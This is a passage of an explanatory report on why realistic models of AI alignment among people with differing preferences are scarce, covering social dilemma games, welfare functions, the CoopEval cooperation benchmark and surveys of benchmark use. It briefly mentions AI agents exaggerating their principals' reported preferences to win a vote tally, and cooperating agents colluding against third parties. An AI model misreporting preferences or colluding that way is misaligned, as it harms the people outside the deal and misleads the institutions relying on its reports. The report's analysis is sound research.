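# Why realistic models of AI alignment in diverse societies are scarce: research incentives, benchmarks and shared testbeds

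## What is scarce, and four explanations of why

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. In a diverse society, people's values differ and sometimes conflict. Many AI systems act for different people or organisations, and what a system does for its own user may harm somebody else. Researchers mostly study such situations in stylised games, which isolate one feature of an interaction by reducing it to a few actions and fixed payoffs. There appear to be far fewer models that start from the measured preferences of real people, include working institutions such as votes or markets, and match observed behaviour when tested.

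In about 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether anyone had done serious game-theoretic work on alignment among numerous and diverse AI systems, billions of individuals and millions of groups. The question appears on the forum's *Game theory* topic page. The user wanted a plausible model in which all of them reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium or, failing that, a proof that no such equilibrium exists. A Pareto-efficient equilibrium is a stable outcome that no change could improve for one party without making another worse off.

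One reply pointed to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict among AI systems; the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports similar work; and a technical paper on Pareto improvements. The writer guessed that such work usually deals with a small number of groups. They knew of toy models but no concrete realistic ones, though they would not have been surprised to learn that some existed. This is weak evidence that realistic models are scarce, since the writer disclaimed any expertise in the area. Anyone checking whether realistic models are missing first needs a clear distinction between them and toy models.

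### Social dilemmas

The toy models are mostly mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. In the smallest version, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs, using the usual letters: R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, T for the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and S for the "sucker's" payoff from cooperating with a defector.

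| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives four conditions for such a table to be a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (R > P, here 3 > 1) and more than cooperating with a defector (R > S, here 3 > 0). It must also yield more than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited (2R > T + S, here 6 > 5). The players must also have at least one motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R, here 5 > 3) or fear (P > S, here 1 > 0).

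These numbers satisfy all four conditions and contain both motives, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating. The related game of Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. Both words refer to payoffs here, not emotions. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T − R, which is 2 in this game, and fear as P − S, which is 1.

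A table like this treats cooperation as a single move. Leibo and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind objected that real dilemmas unfold over time, and that "cooperate" and "defect" should describe policies (rules for choosing actions) rather than individual actions. They also argued that cooperativeness comes in degrees, and that people can often see what the other party is starting to do but act on partial information about everything else. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma that runs over many steps in a simulated world.

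The formal definition keeps the four inequalities and changes where the payoffs come from. It starts from a Markov game, in which the players' joint actions move a world from one state to the next and each player *i* collects a reward *r* at every step. A player's long-term payoff is the expected value of the sum

Σ γᵗ *r*ᵢ(*t*), for *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The researcher then picks a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, policies above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. Pairing policies from the two sets gives four long-term payoffs, and the game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which those payoffs satisfy the inequalities.

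Leibo and colleagues built two such games and trained agents in them using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards in a shared environment. In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a set time. Firing earns no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents learned to fire often where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often where apples grew back quickly. In *Wolfpack*, two agents chase prey, and both earn more if they are both nearby when one catches it.

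Both games had Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so they would be identical in a model that included only the payoff table. The extra detail changed the prediction, because agents with larger neural networks defected more in *Gathering* and less in *Wolfpack*. The researchers' explanation is that defecting takes more skill than cooperating in *Gathering*, where the agent has to aim at a moving rival, while in *Wolfpack* hunting together takes more skill.

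### What differing preferences add

*Gathering* is far from a diverse society. An apple is worth one point to whichever agent collects it, so the two agents compete for apples but agree on what they are worth. People have heterogeneous preferences, which differ in kind and strength between individuals or groups, not only through random noise. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual way of training language models on human ratings because it fits the model to an average preference and so treats human variation "as noise instead of signal".

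In an example with invented numbers, a town of 100 residents has to choose a closing time for its bars. Sixty residents value early closing at 3 and late closing at 0. The other forty value early closing at 1 and late closing at 5.

| | Early closing | Late closing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 residents | 60 × 3 = 180 | 60 × 0 = 0 |
| 40 residents | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
| **Total** | **220** | **200** |
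| **Total with the second group's scale multiplied by 1.2** | **228** | **240** |

Early closing wins by simple addition, 220 to 200. Multiplying the second group's scale by 1.2 makes late closing win, 240 to 228, and any multiplier above 1.125 reverses the result. Nothing the forty residents do can reveal the right multiplier, because a person who values the options at 1 and 5 makes the same choices as a person who values them at 1.2 and 6. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the values people report may not be comparable on one scale.

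Pareto efficiency, the standard in the forum question, does not help the town. Moving from early to late closing hurts the sixty, and moving back hurts the forty, so both outcomes are already Pareto-efficient. Choosing between them takes a welfare function, a rule that combines everybody's utilities into one score. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of these, in which *u*ᵢ is the utility of person *i* and *n* the number of people:

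*w*(α) = ( (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0 the score is the plain average. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it approaches the utility of the worst-off person. On the original numbers, early closing scores higher under all three versions. After the rescaling, late closing has the higher average, but early closing still scores higher under the geometric mean and the worst-off rule because late closing has zero utility for sixty people. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, finds that the behaviour of methods that balance several groups by maximising social welfare also depends strongly on which welfare function the designer picks.

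No action in this town is plainly "cooperative". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an observer can tell from the payoffs which move is cooperative. Here, neither the residents who argue for late closing nor those who argue against it are defecting on anyone. A designer who wants an AI system to be cooperative would first have to specify how much each person's loss counts. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for a single agent that serves several principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. Each principal has a separate utility function, and an action that benefits some may harm others.

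With several AI systems, the institution that combines their reports also matters. Suppose each group has its own system report its preferences to the town. If the town adds up the reports, the system acting for the forty can win by overstating their case by slightly more than an eighth, and the system acting for the sixty can exaggerate in response. The game-theoretic survey treats such strategic reporting as the main issue once heterogeneous alignment becomes a game among several parties. With a majority vote, exaggerating would gain nothing and early closing would win 60 to 40, but the vote would ignore how strongly people feel.

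### What exactly is scarce

In this report, a societal model is one in which many people and AI systems with differing preferences interact under institutions, and the outcome measured is how well those preferences are served. The town is a very small societal model with made-up inputs.

Simulated societies in general are plentiful. Most recent ones use LLM agents, which are large language models with added code that gives them memory, observations and actions. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. The count will include papers that only mention the subject, but it leaves little doubt that the field is large. Some of the simulations have as many as a million agents.

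Models that combine four features seem to be rare. Such a model draws its preferences from data on real people rather than the modeller's imagination. It contains several AI systems that answer to different principals. It measures alignment, meaning how well the people's preferences are served, whereas most simulations measure the spread of a rumour or the shape of a network. It has also passed validation, a check of its output against observations not used to build it.

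Several recent works have some of these features. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) analyses several AI systems, each misaligned in a different way, that compete to influence a human user. If some weighted average of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own, competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned system would. Alignment is the outcome in this model, but there is only one human, so there are no conflicts between people's preferences. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) follows a population of AI farming agents, each with a short written constitution of principles. Agents with more resources make more copies of themselves, so the population's alignment drifts. The paper calls this "obviously a stylized model".

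*AIvilization v0* (2026) comes closer to real people because it reports on a public platform, open since late August 2025, where human users created and instructed agents that then operated in a shared simulated economy. Its evaluation covers whether the society stays active, whether its markets and inequalities resemble real ones, how the parts of the agent design contribute, whether agents keep a coherent identity, and how human steering relates to their development. It does not cover how well the society served its users' differing preferences.

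Validation is weak even in simulations that aim only to imitate human behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations with interacting LLM agents. Subjective checks, such as a judge's opinion that the agents seemed believable, were the main form of validation in 22 of them and the only form in 15. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) mentions better cases, in which platforms compare their output with survey answers, economic behaviour or voter turnout. Critics cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also find that LLM agents tend to converge on an "average persona", so a simulated population may have less varied preferences than the real one.

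All this makes the claim of scarcity plausible, but it still needs to be tested. The literature grows by thousands of items a year across several disciplines, so a validated model of alignment in a town, a market or an online community could have been published in a journal that AI researchers do not read.

### Four explanations

If realistic models are scarce, one possible cause is what AI research rewards. Much of the field measures progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing methods, and researchers can publish a method that beats the previous score. Sorensen and colleagues describe most benchmarks as "monistic", meaning they have a single objective. A societal model yields a score for every person or group, and any overall ranking depends on a welfare function, a contestable rule for combining those scores. If this explanation is correct,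 reviewers would penalise realistic models for lacking standard comparisons, and researchers would concentrate on problems that already have a leaderboard. A richer shared test with a score, such as the multi-agent suite Melting Pot, would draw them away from the simplest games.

Realistic models may also be scarce because simple games are the better scientific instrument. Larooij and Törnberg cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who held that a model meant to deepen understanding of a basic process needs simple assumptions more than realistic detail. Leibo and colleagues argue for a richer model but accept this principle. They write that their sequential games would not have been especially useful if they had led to the same conclusions as payoff tables. GT-HarmBench (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks, derives its scenarios from a small, complete set of games with two players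 and two actions, because choosing scenarios by intuition had led earlier work to concentrate on conflict and overlook failures of coordination. If this explanation is right, researchers would keep using simple games even if reviewers welcomed realistic models and data were free. Findings from simple games should also hold in other settings (external validity), and if they don't, the case for simplicity is much weaker.

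Other researchers attribute the scarcity to the distance between disciplines. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have studied conflicting preferences and the institutions that manage them for generations, but most AI researchers have no training in those fields. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) called for bridges to the social sciences and a common vocabulary. A forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, suggests that most behavioural scientists would doubt whether one system could be aligned with many conflicting users at all. If this explanation is right, AI papers should rarely cite the relevant social science, researchers should repeatedly rediscover known problems, and mixed teams should produce more realistic models. Consistent with this, Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers who build LLM simulations show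 little awareness of older debates about agent-based models, the earlier rule-based simulations of interacting individuals.

The remaining possible explanation is that the necessary data do not exist or that researchers cannot get them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that estimating each person's utility function takes a great deal of data. Observations of AI systems with different principals are scarce because most present cases involve teams of agents under a single principal, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint funding call of 2026. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) adds that nobody observes what would have happened under the policy not chosen, a problem that collecting more data cannot solve. If data are the obstacle, realistic models should appear first where records are easy to obtain.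 Larooij and Törnberg's review offers some support, since comparisons with human data were especially common in simulations of social media, where researchers could use posts from Twitter and Reddit.

These causes can reinforce one another. Researchers cannot build a benchmark without data, and they may get little reward for the work if no benchmark exists. Some evidence fits more than one cause. GT-HarmBench, for example, could reflect the merits of small games or a habit of building benchmarks from them. Other evidence distinguishes between the causes better. Larooij and Törnberg report that none of the 35 simulations included an adequate sensitivity analysis, which tests how much results change when the assumptions do, and that most relied on a single run. Repeating a run takes computing time but no outside data, so missing data cannot explain the single runs, though the computing time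 or weak incentives could.

The history of the older agent-based models, however, suggests that part of the obstacle lies in the models themselves. According to Larooij and Törnberg, journals increasingly demanded calibration (setting a model's parameters from observed data) and validation. Modellers often could not supply either, and from about 2010 the approach lost ground to direct analysis of digital data. Disciplinary distance and a lack of reward do not explain this difficulty very well, because these modellers worked largely within the social sciences and had a strong incentive to validate.

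## Theory: what simple games let researchers prove and compare

Simple games avoid many of the problems that held back the older agent-based models. Their payoffs need no calibration because the researcher chooses them, and researchers can often work out the equilibria in advance, so they know what rational players could achieve. They can also change one feature while keeping the others fixed. A simple game needs few resources to run, and other researchers can repeat it exactly.

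*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) uses a four-cell game to make a general point about learning. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In a single round, the row player should choose Down, which scores one point more than Up whatever the column player does. The column player's best response is Left, which gives the row player 2 points and the column player 1. Over many rounds, the row player can keep choosing Up until the column player notices and switches to Right, after which they get 3 and 2. By repeating an apparently worse move, the row player has taught the column player to do something that benefits both. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching are inseparable when several agents adapt to each other, and that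 there is no prior reason to expect methods built for a single learner to work in that setting. The same effect could occur in a detailed market simulation, but its cause would be much harder to trace.

### CoopEval's four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses simple games to compare institutions. It assumes that AI agents serve different users and that nobody can make all of them care about each other. It tests which of four kinds of interaction rules, called cooperation mechanisms, make cooperation worthwhile for an agent that tries only to earn points for itself.

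In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 and the exploited cooperator gets 0. Under repetition, the same two players meet again after each round with probability δ and remember what happened. Suppose each player's strategy is to cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. A player who follows this strategy expects 2/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who instead always defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.8, the value in the main experiments, the totals are 10 and 7.

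Under reputation, players meet a new partner every round and see a record of that partner's past. One variant, Reputation−, shows only the partner's own recent rounds. Reputation+ also shows the records of the partner's former partners and of those partners' own partners, which can help a player tell whether someone defected to cheat or to punish a cheater.

Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows. For example, a mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. Delegating then never gives a player a lower payoff than playing for oneself, and if both delegate, each gets 2.

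Contracting lets players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If every defector owes the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each keeps 1. Each player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. In the experiments, the agents themselves propose mediators and contracts and choose one by approval voting, in which an agent may approve several proposals.

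The paper's main theorem applies to games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. It requires a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone, and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. With one of the mechanisms, the players can obtain the preferred payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where their strategies remain rational after any history of play, so they can believe each other's threats. Repetition and Reputation+ also need a high enough δ. For Reputation−, the researchers prove only a weaker version, with an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

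Game theorists already knew the ideas behind these proofs, and the paper's contribution was to put them in one framework. The theorem shows that agents can cooperate, not that they will, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

### What the comparison found

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In a public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players name a price and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

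The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points. They ran every match-up of models three times, except under reputation, where partners change every round. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions. To combine the games, the researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score with all models equally common | Score after simulated selection |
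|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 ± 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 ± 0.141 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.321 ± 0.138 | not calculated |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 ± 0.097 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 ± 0.082 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 ± 0.037 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from replicator dynamics, a calculation that repeatedly increases the share of models earning more than the population average and reduces the share of the others. Without a mechanism, this process eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. With repetition, mediation or contracting, it raised the score almost to the level of full cooperation.

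The theorem gives the mechanisms similar guarantees, so it does not predict such different scores. Parts of the ranking are uncertain, because the error ranges of repetition and mediation overlap, as do those of the two reputation variants. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some mechanisms are easier for a model to understand. A contract states the changed incentives openly, whereas a model has to interpret a record of past behaviour. This would fit the lower score of Reputation+, which gives the models more to read, but the experiment did not test the explanation separately.

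Knowing the equilibria also helped the researchers spot behaviour that theory does not predict. A lower chance of future rounds should weaken the incentive to cooperate, but in additional Prisoner's Dilemma tests with reputation, the models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

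This comparison depends on testing every mechanism on the same games. If contracting and reputation had been tested on different games, the gap between 0.801 and 0.227 might have come from the games. The scale also requires the researcher to know the payoffs for full defection and full cooperation. Language models made it possible to keep the players the same as well. Earlier rule-based and trained agents had to be built for a particular mechanism, but the same language model can be given the rules of all four.

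The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark includes no sequential social dilemmas and no agents fine-tuned or equipped with extra software for such games. Tewolde stresses that it compares only one or two implementations of each mechanism, so a reputation system with an agreed social norm might do better. The benchmark also does not measure harm to third parties, although agents that cooperate with each other may be colluding against someone else. Tewolde hopes to extend the work to agents with partial information, problems framed around real situations, and markets.

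The paper calls its populations heterogeneous because they mix different models. All the models pursue points under the same instruction, and none represents a person whose preferences anyone has measured. The benchmark compares institutions, as a societal model would, but it does not include heterogeneous preferences in the sense used in this report.

### Which question a game answers

Whether that omission matters depends on the purpose of the research. Shoham and colleagues complained in 2006 that work on multi-agent learning often left its purpose unstated, which made results hard to compare. They identified five purposes:

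- computing properties of a game, such as its equilibria;
- describing how people or other natural agents learn;
- finding which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other;
- designing agents that share a goal and control a system together;
- designing an agent that earns a high reward among agents with other goals.

They criticised researchers for inventing a learning rule and then proving that it converges to an equilibrium, without explaining why anybody should want that result. Most of the results they surveyed involved two players, often both using the same rule. They recommended stating the criterion for success first, and testing methods on a broad range of games as well as proving theorems. They ran their own tests with GAMUT, an existing testbed that generates games and is open to other researchers.

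None of the five purposes is to find out how well an institution serves people who disagree. Research on agents with a shared goal usually gives them all the same payoff, and research on agents with different goals studies how one of them can do well. Shoham and colleagues did not intend the list to be complete and invited others to add to it. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) replied that only some of the categories matter for economics.

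Even supporters of game theory accept that equilibria become less informative as games become more complex. Shoham and colleagues consider them most instructive in simple games that players repeat many times. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move at random with equal probability, but they point out that players who did this would not win real tournaments. The roboticist Stone (2007) went further in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*. Players in simulated robot soccer act ten times a second on incomplete information, alongside ten teammates and against eleven opponents. The match is formally a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding its equilibria with the methods of the time. A researcher who moves to a realistic model may therefore lose the theoretical prediction that made CoopEval's odd results recognisable.

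### From a model to the world

Economists have had a similar argument about their own models, and one of their favourite examples is an exercise by Thomas Schelling. He asked readers to scatter dimes and pennies over an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty. A coin might be "content" if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The reader moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and continues until none is left. Sharply separated neighbourhoods usually form, even though no coin needs all its neighbours to be of its own kind to be content. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, repeated the exercise with a computer program and got the same result.

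Schelling concluded only that such an exercise can refute the belief that strong segregation must come from strong prejudice, and show that another mechanism could produce segregation. Sugden thinks Schelling also wanted to persuade readers of something about real cities, and asks what could justify inferring that from the model.

One answer treats a model as a thought experiment that isolates a cause, as a laboratory does by shutting out disturbances. Sugden objects that Schelling made up his checkerboard city rather than deriving it by removing complications from a real one. He proposes instead that such models describe "credible worlds", imaginary places that could exist given what is known about how people behave. Just as someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia may expect it in Cleveland, someone who has understood the checkerboard city may expect its causes to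 operate in real cities.

This is an inductive inference. A robust result, one that survives changes to the grid, the thresholds and other arbitrary details, can strengthen it. So can assumptions about behaviour that are credible in the way a realistic novel is credible, although its characters never lived. Sugden does not claim to have a complete test of credibility. His later *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* compares his account with the views that models isolate causes and that they only explore concepts.

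By this standard, a trading platform where two AI agents can sign contracts is a credible world, and CoopEval gives some reason to expect contracts to help on real platforms. That reason is weaker if real users want things the game does not represent.

### Starting simple or starting descriptive

Researchers who build agent-based models disagree about how to find out which details matter. Some follow the slogan KISS, "keep it simple, stupid". They start with the simplest model possible and add a feature only when the model fails without it. Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss countered with KIDS, "keep it descriptive, stupid". They would start with the model that fits the available evidence most directly, including expert opinion and anecdotes, and simplify it only when the evidence justifies it. Their example was a simulation of household water use in which people influence each other.

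For the town that has to choose a closing time for its bars, a KISS modeller might begin with two groups and a vote. A KIDS modeller might begin by interviewing residents and bar owners, build their answers into the model, and then remove details one at a time to see which affect the result. The KISS modeller may miss an important difference between residents because the model contains no sign of it, while the KIDS modeller may end up with a model that nobody understands.

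Edmonds accepts that risk in some cases. *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding* (Edmonds, 2023) argues that an adequate model of some phenomena may have to be too complex for modellers to understand completely. Modellers generally expect that level of understanding and hope to find a "sweet spot" where a model is both manageable and good enough. Another of his papers, *Simplicity is not truth-indicative*, argues that if the evidence supports two theories equally, the simpler one is no more likely to be true, though it grants that simple theories have practical advantages. Practical advantages such as low cost and easy repetition are good reasons to use the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they are not evidence that a society resembles it.

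The choice also depends on what the model is for. Evans, Grimm and colleagues (2013) describe a long-standing distinction in ecology between strategic models, which are kept simple to reveal general principles, and tactical models, which are more complex so they can predict a particular system. A strategic model could show why adding up reported preferences rewards exaggeration, but predicting whether one real town would be happier with late closing requires a tactical model.

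### When differing preferences change the result

A strategic model can leave out differences between people if those differences do not interact with the cause under study. In Sugden's general account, a model shows how an outcome depends on one cause when everything else that might affect the outcome has the values the modeller chose. Applying the model to the world assumes that the relationship also holds at other values. This follows if the effects of separate causes add up, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill believed to be true of all social phenomena. Sugden finds Mill's argument inadequate. Even if a society consists only of individuals, the same cause may have different effects in different circumstances.

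Some differences in preferences do not change a game's equilibria. This is the case when all of one player's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, as with the forty residents in the bar example.

Other differences between players do affect some institutions more than others. Suppose one player in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma hardly minds mutual defection, valuing it at 1.8 instead of 1. The game is still a social dilemma. With δ = 0.8, this player still expects 10 points from permanent cooperation, but defecting at once now yields 3 + (0.8 × 1.8)/0.2, or 10.2. The other player has no harsher punishment than to defect forever, so repetition can no longer sustain permanent cooperation unless δ rises to at least 5/6. The contract with a payment of 2 points and the mediator described earlier both still work, because cooperating yields 2 points and defecting at most 1.8. Since one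 player's preferences can disable one institution and not others, a ranking of institutions obtained with identical players might not hold when players differ.

The difficulty is greater in the bar example because neither closing time is better for everyone than the other. The theorem therefore does not apply, and no cooperative outcome can be put at 1 on the scale. Tewolde and colleagues note that their games are dilemmas only if the payoffs include everything an agent cares about.

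Game theorists advised the American communications regulator on its auctions of radio spectrum. Stone argues that the simplifications needed for the analysis repeatedly led to auction rules that bidders could exploit, though many people count these auctions among the successes of game theory.

Defenders of simple games can reply that such interactions are a reason to study more simple games. The example with the value of 1.8 is itself a simple game, and the interaction is easy to see because only one number changed. Schelling's model also allows differing preferences, and he suggested a version in which dimes want half their neighbours to be dimes while pennies are satisfied with a third. Researchers could run CoopEval with many sets of payoffs and map where each mechanism stops working. In a detailed simulation with hundreds of changing parts, they might see cooperation collapse without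 knowing why.

This is a good answer to the objection that simple games cannot represent differing preferences, but it does not yet justify conclusions about real societies. Sugden points out that robustness checks only compare models with other models. CoopEval's additional tests varied the chance of another round and the length of the visible history, but not the players' preferences. Experiments are needed to test whether results from games carry over to other settings. A map of payoffs could show that repetition fails for people who value mutual defection at 1.8, but researchers would still need data on real people to find out how many hold that preference.

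## Counts of published work: which environments researchers use

Several groups have counted the environments and datasets that appear in published papers. Their results only partly support the view that the field is devoted to small games.

### Multi-agent reinforcement learning

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. They searched a preprint archive for terms such as "Multi-agent RL", added papers from reference lists, and kept only peer-reviewed work on cooperative learning, in which the agents share a goal and a reward. They recorded by hand which environments each paper used and how it reported its results.

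| Environment | What the agents do | Papers (of 75) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) | Fight as a team against another group of units in a video game | 37 | 49% |
| Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) | Move among landmarks and other agents, for example to cover every landmark without colliding | 33 | 44% |
| Matrix games | Choose moves in a payoff table | 9 | 12% |
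| MazeBase | Perform simple tasks such as crossing a traffic junction | 7 | 9% |

The 75 papers used 29 environments. Some papers used more than one, so the shares overlap, and between 37 and 70 papers used at least one of the two leading suites, SMAC and MPE. SMAC supplied 46.9% of the evaluation data the researchers collected and MPE supplied 20.3%, about two-thirds in total.

SMAC runs on the commercial game StarCraft II rather than a stylised game. Its agents see only part of the battlefield, and Gorsane and colleagues describe it as one of the most computationally demanding environments in the field. Only nine papers use payoff tables. The main attractions of simple games, low computing requirements and known equilibria, therefore cannot explain why SMAC became the most popular choice. The survey mentions other attractions, including maps of varying difficulty, a common software interface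 and free implementations of standard algorithms.

All agents on a SMAC team share the goal of winning, and most papers report the percentage of battles won. The survey was unlikely to find heterogeneous preferences because it excluded papers about agents with different goals. Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to work on competitive and mixed settings, including Melting Pot.

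They also found that sharing a suite did not make results reliable. Researchers had no agreed set of SMAC maps and could pick the ones that suited their method. On 14 maps, the algorithm QMIX outperformed the earlier VDN. When Gorsane and colleagues repeated the analysis with six of those maps, a common number for a paper, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn from less experience than QMIX. By 2021 the best algorithms won close to 100% of battles on most of the popular maps, which left little room to measure progress.

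*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022. SMAC was still the most common environment by a large margin, followed by MPE, and newer environments had gained little popularity. But researchers had begun to drop the easiest SMAC maps. Its creators had found that an algorithm could solve SMAC by memorising what to do at each step, because nothing in it happened at random. They released SMACv2, which randomises starting positions and unit types.

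Evidence from after 2022 is weaker. *POGEMA* (2024), which introduces a pathfinding benchmark, states that most papers with new multi-agent algorithms use SMAC, but it gives no count. A review, *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls structured games such as SMAC and MPE the foundation of many algorithms. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025), *QSIM* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) all use SMAC, SMACv2 and MPE. The old suites are therefore still in use, but three papers are too few to establish how common they are. *Support-Preserving Distillation* says its maps and data were chosen to keep its scores directly comparable with earlier ones.

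### Language-model agents

Research on language models has produced far more benchmarks, but few of the prominent ones involve several agents. Tewolde and colleagues checked three public leaderboards, Artificial Analysis, LLM Stats and Vellum, which together tracked hundreds of benchmarks in April 2026. They found only two on multi-agent systems, one of which was Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. They describe the other as testing knowledge of finance, which suggests that it measures what a model knows about markets more than how it deals with other agents.

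This count appears in a footnote without criteria for what qualifies as multi-agent. It also measures what leaderboards display, which may differ a good deal from what researchers build. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes GTBench, which contains ten classic games, including board games, card games, negotiations and auctions, and GameBench, which covers nine game environments. Multi-agent tests therefore exist, but the leaderboards display almost none of them.

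Hao and colleagues sort studies into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive systems. They consider most realistic environments to be mixed-motive, and describe research on language models in such settings as having only recently begun. They represent the payoff of agent *i* as

*u*ᵢ = αᵢ *v*ᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) *v*

where *v*ᵢ is the agent's private payoff, *v* is a payoff that the whole group shares, and αᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to its own interest. Agents can differ in their private payoffs and in how selfish they are, but *v* is the same for everyone. The town that has to choose a closing time has no such common payoff until somebody picks a welfare function.

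The appendix to CoopEval gives a rough idea of the settings in which researchers have tested language models for cooperation. It names ten studies:

- One uses a range of repeated games with two players and two actions, and another uses only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.
- Two use the donor game, in which a player can pay a cost to give someone else a larger benefit.
- Two test contracts, and between them cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods games and sequential social dilemmas.
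- Two place social dilemmas in a moral context.
- Two simulate societies that play a public goods game.

By these descriptions, at least four of the ten rely entirely on small games with fixed payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues listed the work closest to their own, which is about social dilemmas, so this count can't be used to estimate the share in the whole literature.

*The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how longer memory affects cooperation between LLM agents, also uses four repeated social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. It measures cooperation by how often players choose the action the researchers defined as cooperative. This measure is simple and can be compared across games, but it would not work for the town's choice of closing time.

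Much of the research on multi-agent reinforcement learning uses detailed worlds in which all agents share a single goal. The studies of language models listed above include conflicting interests, but often in worlds with only a few possible actions.

### Datasets across machine learning

Researchers throughout machine learning commonly concentrate on a few shared tests. Koch, Denton and colleagues studied this pattern in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using records from Papers With Code, a site where researchers catalogued papers, datasets and results. Their main analysis covered 133 tasks, such as face recognition and machine translation, and 26,691 papers that used 2,063 datasets.

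They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If the papers on a task used *n* datasets, and *x*ᵢ is the number of times they used dataset *i*, the coefficient is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*² *x̄*)

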